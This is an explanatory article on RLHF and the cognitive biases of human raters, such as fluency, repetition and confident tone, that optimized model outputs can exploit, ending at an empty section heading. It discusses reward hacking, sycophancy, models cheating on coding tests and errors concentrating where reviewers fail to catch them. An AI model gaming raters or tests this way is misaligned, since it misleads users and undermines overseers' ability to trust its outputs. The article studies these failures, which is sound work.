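# Cognitive biases of human evaluators that optimized outputs can exploit

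## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, who may be paid annotators, subject experts or ordinary users, score the answers or choose between them. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answers raters liked. OpenAI used RLHF for the first ChatGPT, and developers have used some version of it for most chat assistants since then.

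Training on human ratings rewards a model for winning approval, the favourable judgment a rater gives. Approval usually accompanies quality, but a rater who relies on an easily seen cue, such as smooth prose, a confident tone, length or technical vocabulary, may approve of an answer that has the cue without the quality. When many raters err in the same direction, the error is a bias, and averaging more ratings does not remove it. Training can then reward the model for supplying the cue.

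### The training steps

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

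Those later stages follow a pattern from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers.

Raters then compare the model's answers. In the simplest arrangement, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time because one ranking yields many pairs (6 from four answers, 36 from nine). The records of which answer raters preferred in each pair are called preference data.

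Next, OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. This is a second language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The number predicts how much raters would approve of the answer, even if no person has read it.

In the final step, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI ran this loop 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, without using human labels in this step. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model limited how much the language model could exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated model's answers and repeat the process.

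Raters never see most of the answers that their judgments shape. The reward model carries a bias that affects a few thousand rankings over to every answer it scores during training. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on pairs of ranked answers, without a separate reward model, but it depends on the same kind of preference data.

### What a choice records

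Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, then exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so the formula predicts that A wins about 62% of the time. For a gap of 2, it predicts about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 3.0 and 2.5 give the same result as scores of 10.0 and 9.5. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's worth.

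Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair. If the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.47 and the correction is modest. If it scores 0.5 lower, the loss is about 0.97 and the correction is larger.

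Each comparison enters this calculation as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, without the rater's reason for the choice. Suppose one rater picks answer A because she looked up a date in answer B and found it wrong, and another picks A because it sounded more confident. Both choices produce the same record and change the scores by the same amount.

Suppose that, over many pairs of equally accurate answers, raters pick the more confident one 62% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices put the confident answers about 0.5 ahead. Collecting ten times as many ratings would only make that 0.5 estimate more precise. Random errors are less of a concern because the formula can accommodate a noisy or unreliable rater, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. But a bias that raters share is scored as if it were quality, and the reward model may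 then exaggerate it.

Raters often record more than which reply they prefer, but little of the extra information reaches the reward model. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred one reply, but Lambert reports that training reduced this to a binary signal. InstructGPT's raters marked whether an answer contained made-up information, but the reward model's loss function uses only the comparisons.

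Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a rater can choose badly. The rater may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or may reward confidence in a false answer.

### Who the raters are and what they see

Paid workers produce most of the preference data behind the best-known assistants. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI screened candidates by having them rank answers, flag sensitive text and write replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the rankings and flags. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey,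 about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

A few raters can produce much of the data. *WebGPT* (2021), a project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, used 56 contractors, most of whom had degrees, and five of them produced around half the data. In a group like this, one person's habits of judgment can substantially affect the data.

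InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with roughly 50% by chance, which is decent consistency for a hard task. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because two raters misled by the same cue also agree. A screening test based on agreement would pass both, unless the researchers who set the standard had resisted the cue.

Collecting human ratings has since become an industry. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers batches of comparisons every week for about six weeks, with one of the smaller deals costing around $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases and set priorities.

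In OpenAI's final evaluations, raters had to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions defined each term. Helpful answers, for example, used clear language and didn't ramble, and truthful ones didn't make up details. In borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. For the training data, however, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluations. So a rater who chose a helpful answer over a more accurate one in the training data may have been following instructions. It is worth checking the raters' instructions before attributing a pattern in preference data to human psychology.

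An InstructGPT rater saw one answer at a time, rated its overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. The rater then ranked all the answers to that prompt. OpenAI encouraged ties when two answers seemed about equal, but dropped them from reward-model training. In Anthropic's early interface, the rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, and says researchers have done little to study the effect of small changes.

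Users of a finished product can also give feedback. A chat application may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or occasionally show two answers side by side. Nobody has screened or trained these users, or paid them to check the answers, but they know what they wanted, whereas a paid rater often has to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, while the Bradley-Terry formula needs a preferred answer and a rejected one, so developers who want to train on these ratings need a different algorithm.

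A user who rates replies in her own conversation may be judging how a model responded to her own opinions. Lambert lists an open question that he traces to the researcher John Schulman: should the person who writes a prompt also rate the answers? The concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is hard to tell from outside how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is used in training. According to Lambert, user feedback may train future models or only help compare existing ones, depending on the application.

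### Human ratings beside automatic rewards

When RLHF first succeeded, human comparisons were the only practical source of this kind of signal. By 2026 there were several others. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program comes with tests, software can check the result without a reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so a confident tone does not raise the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 reasoning model. The last stage of R1's training, however, combined checkable problems with reward models built on preferences, as Lambert summarizes it.

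The approach requires a clear ground truth, as *RubricHub* (2026) observes, and a cover letter or a condolence note has none. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for such tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. An AI grader checks an answer against each item and combines the results into a reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its items range from a nearly mechanical check, whether the response contains exactly five artifacts, to a matter of taste, whether its language is engaging and stimulates curiosity. On matters of taste, the reward is only as good as the grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this strong dependence on the grader as the tradeoff for extending rewards to open-ended work.

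AI graders can also stand in for raters in ordinary comparisons. Lambert puts the cost of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI model's judgment at less than a cent. People still play a part in the process. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, they write the principles that a model uses to pick the better of two answers. Some developers expect the shift to go further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for Google DeepMind that does not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

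Nobody outside the companies can say what percentage of current training still depends on human approval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as a sign that rubrics and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that AI feedback has clearly not replaced human data completely, and that companies often regard their human data as a major advantage. He also cites research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult cases to people and the rest to AI.

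One book gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The bias in human data must be low only in comparison with AI data, because the same book lists sycophancy, wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that can enter preference data and pass into a model.

Human judgment remains the standard for qualities that depend largely on people's opinions, such as tone, clarity, tact, whether advice suits the person who asked for it, and whether a reply on a political subject is fair. Human approval probably matters less than it did in 2022 for whether a model gets a proof right. It still matters for how the model explains the proof, which is where smooth prose and a confident manner can influence ratings most.

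Judging such an explanation properly can take time, because a rater has to know some pharmacology or look it up to decide whether an account of a drug interaction is accurate and complete. People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, such as "does this read as if an expert wrote it?" instead of "is this accurate?" Psychologists call this kind of shortcut a heuristic. It usually works, because people who know a subject tend to write about it with more assurance and detail than people who don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from decades of survey research and psychology that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, especially when the question is unfamiliar or involves values. They accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. In their analysis of rating data, removing the least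 consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree about what counts as harmful, so that figure is a poor guide to how often raters get facts wrong.

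## What makes a rater's bias exploitable

A rater who takes assured, detailed writing as a sign of expertise will usually be right. The shortcut becomes a weakness that training can exploit when four conditions hold:

1. Raters rely on a cue because checking the quality itself is costly.
2. A model can produce the cue without the quality.
3. Producing the cue is cheaper than producing the quality.
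4. Optimization finds the cheaper route.

These conditions are also the premises of an argument that training on approval will inflate cues at the expense of quality. Each premise faces a serious objection, and if a premise is false for a particular cue, the argument fails for that cue.

### Useful cues and useful style

The objection to the first premise is that cues such as confidence are often valid. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers sound confident but only 20% of the wrong ones do. Out of 100 answers, 40 are confident and correct and 10 are confident and wrong. Trusting the confident answers is therefore sensible, because the rater is right about them 80% of the time with almost no effort.

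If training then makes every answer sound confident without changing which ones are correct, the same rule is right 50% of the time, although the rater has done nothing differently. A cue's validity depends on the set of answers, and training changes that set. So the objection is correct about the answers a model gave before training but offers little reassurance about those it gives afterwards. The objection is stronger where answers are easy to check. Someone who runs a suggested command finds out at once whether it works and doesn't need the cue.

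The second premise is needed because style has real value. Clear headings help a reader find the relevant part of an answer, and plain sentences help her understand it, so a rater who rewards them may be reporting a real benefit. Some cues are also hard to separate from quality. For example, a formal proof that a proof-checking program accepts is very strong evidence that the theorem holds. A rater is therefore biased only to the extent that the rater rewards a cue more than it is worth to the reader.

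### Dividing effort between quality and cue

A small model shows how much depends on the third premise. Let q be the quality of an answer and c the amount of the cue in it. Raters respond to both:

Approval = q + b·c

Here b is how many units of quality one unit of cue is worth in the raters' eyes. If the cue has no value to readers, an unbiased rater has b = 0. Both quality and cue take effort to produce:

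Effort = (kq·q² + kc·c²) / 2

The constants kq and kc set how much effort each one takes. Because the terms are squared, each extra unit takes more effort than the one before. Total effort is limited.

At the best mix, a little more effort buys the same approval whether it goes into quality or into the cue. An extra unit of quality adds 1 to approval and costs kq·q. An extra unit of cue adds b and costs kc·c. Setting 1/(kq·q) equal to b/(kc·c) gives:

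c/q = b·kq/kc

Suppose b = 0.5 and quality takes ten times as much effort as the same amount of cue, with kq = 10 and kc = 1. The model then supplies five units of cue per unit of quality. With 5 units of effort, an answer with no cue would have a quality of 1 and an approval of 1. The answer that maximizes approval has a quality of about 0.53, about 2.67 units of cue, and an approval of about 1.87. Compared with the answer with no cue, its approval is 87% higher and its quality is 47% lower.

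Other values give very different results. The last column compares the quality of the approval-maximizing answer with the quality the same effort would produce if none of it went into the cue.

| Weight on the cue (b) | Cost of quality relative to cue (kq/kc) | Cue per unit of quality | Quality retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 95% |

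The raters in the first three rows have the same bias. When good answers are easy to produce, that bias does almost no harm, because improving the answer is an easier way to win approval than exploiting the bias. For example, a current model can name the capital of France at least as easily as it can bluff.

The model can also represent a real taste for style. Suppose the costs are those in the first row and each unit of the cue is worth 0.2 units of quality to the reader, but raters still reward it at 0.5. The best mix for the reader has two units of cue per unit of quality, while training still supplies five. With 5 units of effort, the reader gets a total value of about 1.07, roughly 10% less than the 1.18 she would get from the best mix. This is still slightly more than the value of 1 she would get from an answer that ignored style.

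More effort raises both quality and the cue. With 17.5 units of effort instead of 5, quality returns to 1 and the five-to-one mix stays the same. So a new model can be more accurate than its predecessor and still be more padded or overconfident than readers want. The formula leaves out some limits that apply with real raters, such as their irritation when a cue is overused.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI, arguing that rewarding a measurable task may degrade performance on one nobody can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that a trained model will put too little effort into the dimensions of quality its evaluation leaves out, provided the evaluation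 has some influence on its behaviour. They conclude that this distortion is structural and that developers cannot eliminate it with patches. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion but not its size.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how much effort real improvement takes relative to manipulation, which this literature mostly assumes rather than measures. Wang and Huang give the example of formatting, which is easy to improve, and factual accuracy, which is hard. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), which models people trying to get a good result from an automated classifier, assumes that real improvement takes at least as much effort as manipulation. The assumption is plausible for language models, because a model can carry a confident tone over from one subject to all the others but has to learn the facts of each subject separately.

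The way raters score answers can affect whether exploiting a bias takes less effort than improving the answer. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a student who can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both the test and homework scores, while an hour of either shortcut adds 4 points to only one of them. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating raises it by 4 points and an hour of study by 3. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study raises the grade by 3 points and an hour of either shortcut by 2. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a grading rule can induce the wanted effort only if the student can't score better by moving that effort into unwanted activities.

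*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) gives a simpler test for the case where effort rises in proportion to the amount produced. The test divides each feature's weight in the score by the effort needed to raise that feature. If the feature with the highest result is a real improvement, the evaluator can use the true standard without adjusting for gaming. By this test, a rater's bias towards long answers would be harmless on questions where getting the facts right is the easiest way to score.

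### How optimization finds the cue without intent

The fourth premise does not require a model to know its raters' weaknesses or set out to use them, though the word "exploit" can suggest this. Wang and Huang, for example, say only that a trained model behaves as if it were dividing its effort to maximize a score, which it can do without representing the rater, the bias or the trade-off.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the mechanism exactly for an idealized version of RLHF. The starting model gives a range of answers to a prompt. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to appear in answers with larger multipliers.

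Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to some prompt state a guess as if it were a fact, and that raters' preference for confidence gives those answers a reward 0.5 higher than the rest. If β = 2, the odds of getting one of them rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and their share goes from 10% to 23%. If β = 4, their share goes to 45%. The procedure only makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the overconfident ones happened to score higher.

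The fourth premise is weak when the starting model rarely shows the behaviour. By the same formula, if one answer in a thousand had stated a guess as fact, β = 4 would raise the share to only 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues find that optimization has almost no effect on a behaviour that the starting model nearly always or nearly never shows. They attribute the bias to the preference data and argue that optimization only amplifies it.

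Training teams can also notice what is happening and correct it by rewriting the raters' instructions or adjusting the reward model to give a cue less credit. In the effort model, this lowers b. The last row of the table shows that cutting b from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the quality retained from 53% to 95%, even though quality still takes ten times the effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports this objection with a different model. Optimizing an incomplete goal indefinitely can drive real value arbitrarily low under certain conditions, but letting people update the goal along the way can lead to better outcomes.

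Wang and Huang reply that new gaming tends to follow each fix, in a dimension nobody was monitoring. They offer this as a general observation and do not measure how often it happens. How well a team can correct a bias probably depends on the cue. A team can count words to see that answers are getting longer. To see that answers are becoming more persuasive but not more accurate, someone has to do the laborious checking that the raters skipped, and the people on the team may share the raters' bias.

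### Bias, noise, ignorance and taste

A rater's surprising choice may be noise rather than the result of an exploitable bias. Suppose a rater compares two explanations of a drug interaction, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong about the dose, and picks the polished one. She may have clicked the wrong button, in which case she or another rater would probably choose differently if the comparison were repeated.

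A rater may not know the correct dose of a drug. If raters who don't know it pick at random, their ignorance only adds noise. If most of them choose the more polished answer instead, their errors favor the same kind of answer and become a bias. Ignorance and bias therefore often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A reference book would help a rater who lacks the fact, but not one who feels no need to look it up.

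Or she may have noticed the wrong dose and preferred the polished answer anyway, because she wanted a readable overview and planned to ask a pharmacist about the dose. One way to tell a preference from an error is to point out the mistake and ask her again. If she keeps her choice, it reflects what she values in an answer, but if she changes it, she had treated the polish as a sign of accuracy.

Noise alone can do harm, because a search for high scores also finds answers that scored well by luck. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this matters in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors in the reward are unrelated to quality, stronger optimization still leads to better answers if very large errors are rare enough. If they are more common, a model can get huge rewards from a few flukes while its answers are on average no better than before training. Very large errors appeared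 to be rare enough in the open reward models they tested, but they add that in practice errors do not seem to be unrelated to quality. A shared bias towards a cue can produce such a relation, because effort spent on the cue is no longer available for quality.

### Raters with no settled preference

The rater may also have had no real preference and chosen something because the task required it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated their conversations with AI models. On three occasions, one person rated the same exchange, in which "Hello" was followed by a greeting and an offer of help. The scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

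They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot. In one of the 14, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the count of 25 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. To classify the cases, the researchers also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about a greeting.

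Their 18.6% figure for reversed harm verdicts comes from another dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might make to a model, so the raters never judged a model's answers. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, on which a majority can flip easily.

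Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. In their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the comparison covered all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be about 11%. The published 18.6% is close to the combined count, 28 out of 150, so it may overstate the effect of removing the inconsistent raters.

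Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how widely they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme will therefore look less consistent than someone who gives the whole theme similar scores. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction and doesn't just add random noise. It could also mean some of these raters were making finer distinctions.

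The repeated ratings in PRISM are better evidence that some recorded preferences reflect little actual opinion. A rater with no opinion of her own may be especially easy to sway with a cue, since she has nothing to weigh against it. If many such raters responded to the same cue, they would appear to share a preference.

### Errors in unknown places

Even a small rate of systematic error can be dangerous if nobody knows where the errors are. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) studies this problem for debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges. Irving models the person as an oracle, a source that answers any question, with some randomness. If the oracle is systematically wrong about a question, asking again doesn't help, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

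Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that it is unknown which ones. He lets one debater, Bob, overwrite the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. The other debater, Alice, wins only if her argument survives any changes Bob makes. An argument that passes this test does not depend on the human being right about any particular small set of questions.

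Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could check ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer to compare with the human's. He also worried that the test might be too strict. If ε is 1% and there are 10,000 questions, Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If a claim depends on only 20 of them, he can overwrite all 20, and Alice loses even when she is right. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes supply more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought that the theory of error needed more detail. He argued that tired or ill people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulation, including sycophancy, can produce directed and predictable ones.

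Irving also points out that a human who is rarely wrong on the questions people normally ask could be wrong much more often on the questions trained debaters bring up. The same applies to raters. Suppose raters misjudge 2% of a model's answers before training, and training then shifts the model towards the kinds of answers they misjudge. If those answers come to make up 30% of its output, the raters' error rate rises to about 30%, even though their judgment is no worse.

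In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when AI systems do safety research, optimizing that research for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment reveals about a model's future behaviour. They set aside the possibility that the AI is deliberately sabotaging the work, because their argument does not need it.

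Training could lower the share of errors that reviewers find simply by removing the ones they catch most often. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of one half and 10% of the other, for an overall detection rate of 50%. If training then eliminates errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 5 of the easy errors and 45 of the hard ones remain. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only about 9 of the 50, or 18%. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued optimization could also make errors harder and harder to spot.

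They argue for the claim but do not measure it. Their examples of current failures include convincing but false proofs and models that cheat on impossible coding tests, and they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. A direct test would use answers established independently of the reviewers (gold labels) to compare how many errors the same reviewers miss before and after a model is trained on human approval.

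## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Raters can feel how easily an answer reads before they check any of its facts. Psychologists call this feeling of ease "processing fluency". In experiments going back to the 1970s, people rated claims as truer when they were easier to take in, even if the reason for the ease had nothing to do with the facts. Most of that evidence comes from single trivia statements, so applying it to long answers from a language model is an inference.

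Several things make text easier to process. Dark print on a white page takes less effort to read than pale print, and simple wording takes less effort than difficult wording. For example, Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, made a passage about regulating technology harder to read by using "falsify" where the easier version had "reject". Familiar ideas are easier to follow than strange ones. A statement is also easier to process the second time, even for people who don't remember having seen it.

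### How ease turns into belief

A reader who doesn't know whether Osorno is in Chile may still find the statement "Osorno is in Chile" easy to read. The ease may come from clear print, from having seen the sentence before, or from how well it fits with other things she knows. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) describes the usual explanation that people notice such feelings more readily than their causes. The reader therefore treats the ease as evidence that Osorno is in Chile. This inference is sometimes justified, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one.

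The effect depends partly on what the reader expected. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a memory experiment with invented words. Participants wrongly claimed to have seen easy-to-read inventions such as HENSION more often than real words or awkward inventions such as STOFWUS. Real words are even easier to read, but readers expect them to be. Similarly, ease of reading affects truth judgments more when an easy statement follows a run of harder ones. A rater who compares several answers in a row may therefore respond to how easily each one reads relative to the others.

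### Print contrast

The Osorno example comes from Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

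The effect was small, and later results vary widely. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, put it at 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). They list a later study that found no significant overall effect of legibility, another that found an effect of 0.51, and an experiment by Christian Unkelbach with effects between 1.09 and 1.65. Because the results vary so much, print contrast is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its strength.

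The claim that hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully is also doubtful. In one experiment, participants were asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, and those who read the question in a difficult font were more likely to notice that it should have said Noah. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) notes that later research has questioned such findings. An unusual font may simply attract attention.

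### Repetition

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. Students became more certain that the statements repeated in every session were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

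*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne et al., 2010) combined 51 studies of the truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter. When people rated repeated and new statements together, the repeated ones scored 0.50 standard deviations higher.

Those averages rest on incomplete data. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, planned to update the analysis but concluded that many papers reported too little data for a valid estimate. For 23 of the 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues had used other studies to estimate the spread of the ratings. Henderson and her co-authors also worried that journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates an average.

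Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect size of 0.37. They also had to fill in missing figures, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, against 50% with no effect.

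Some experimental conditions changed the effect a great deal:

| Condition | Effect of repetition | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People read the statements passively at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People did an unrelated task with them at first | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People judged their truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
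| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| A cue marked the statements as true at first | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| A cue marked the statements as false at first | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the studies. The result for people who judged truth from the start matters most for raters, because judging truth is often part of their job. It suggests that repetition would affect them much less than it affects someone scrolling through a news feed. But Ye and colleagues say this protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

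Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) also found the effect in a large experiment, reported in *The Trajectory of Truth*. A journal accepted their plan before the results were known, which avoids the problem of selective publication. In data from 567 people, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on the rating scale and new ones 4.14. The effect appeared at every delay they tested, from immediately to one month.

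### Whether knowledge protects

Knowing the facts doesn't reliably remove the effect. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it persisted when participants had the relevant knowledge and when they were paid for accuracy. The climate study found that repetition increased belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who endorsed climate science. Ye and colleagues report that repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer, but *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) found that it did. A higher rating need not mean belief, since someone can move from "certainly false" to "probably false".

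The illusion of truth may even require some knowledge of the topic. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) cite a 1989 experiment that found no illusion for topics participants said they knew nothing about. One possible reason is that statements about a completely strange topic never become familiar enough to feel easy to process.

These results are compatible with the low figure for people who judged truth from the start. Ye and colleagues suggest that asking about truth early prompts people to recall what they know, so they rely less on ease. A pharmacist who knows the right dose of a drug could therefore still miss a wrong one in a smoothly written answer if she was rating it for helpfulness. The trivia experiments did not test this, but it is a plausible extension of them.

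### Is ease a reasonable cue?

Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. They note that experiments usually make ease unrelated to truth on purpose, but in ordinary life the two may go together. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and any fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true version more often than any particular false one.

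They make the argument precise with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true)·P(true) / [P(fluent | true)·P(true) + P(fluent | false)·P(false)]

If hearing a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, the two fluency terms cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those a person has heard. Suppose that share is 90%, and that people judge 60% of fluent statements true, roughly the rate in one experiment. Out of 100 statements, they correctly accept 54 of the 90 true ones and reject 4 of the 10 false ones, so they are right 58% of the time, which is better than guessing.

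The calculation shows that believing familiar statements is sensible when most of what a person hears is true. It doesn't show that ease helps to separate true statements from false ones, because it assumes that both kinds are equally easy. Reber and Unkelbach suggested that false statements might be harder to process because they fit less well with existing knowledge, but had no evidence for this at the time. Later experiments give it limited support. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, but the difference disappears when they don't know which are true.

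Other experiments support the idea that people learn from experience to link ease of reading with truth. Unkelbach gave participants a training session in which the easily legible, high-contrast statements were always false. Participants then began to treat both high contrast and repetition as signs of falsehood. Silva and colleagues, however, found that training on contrast did not affect judgments of repetition when both varied at once. In their experiments, the link between repetition and truth was also harder to reverse than the link between contrast and truth.

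The setting also affects what people take familiarity to mean. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, found that repetition could also strengthen the impression that a statement was used as fake news on social media. Béna, Corneille and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Tests Replicate Corneille et al.'s (2020) Fake News by Repetition Effect*, confirmed this with 540 participants after correcting programming errors in the original experiments.

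### When every answer is fluent

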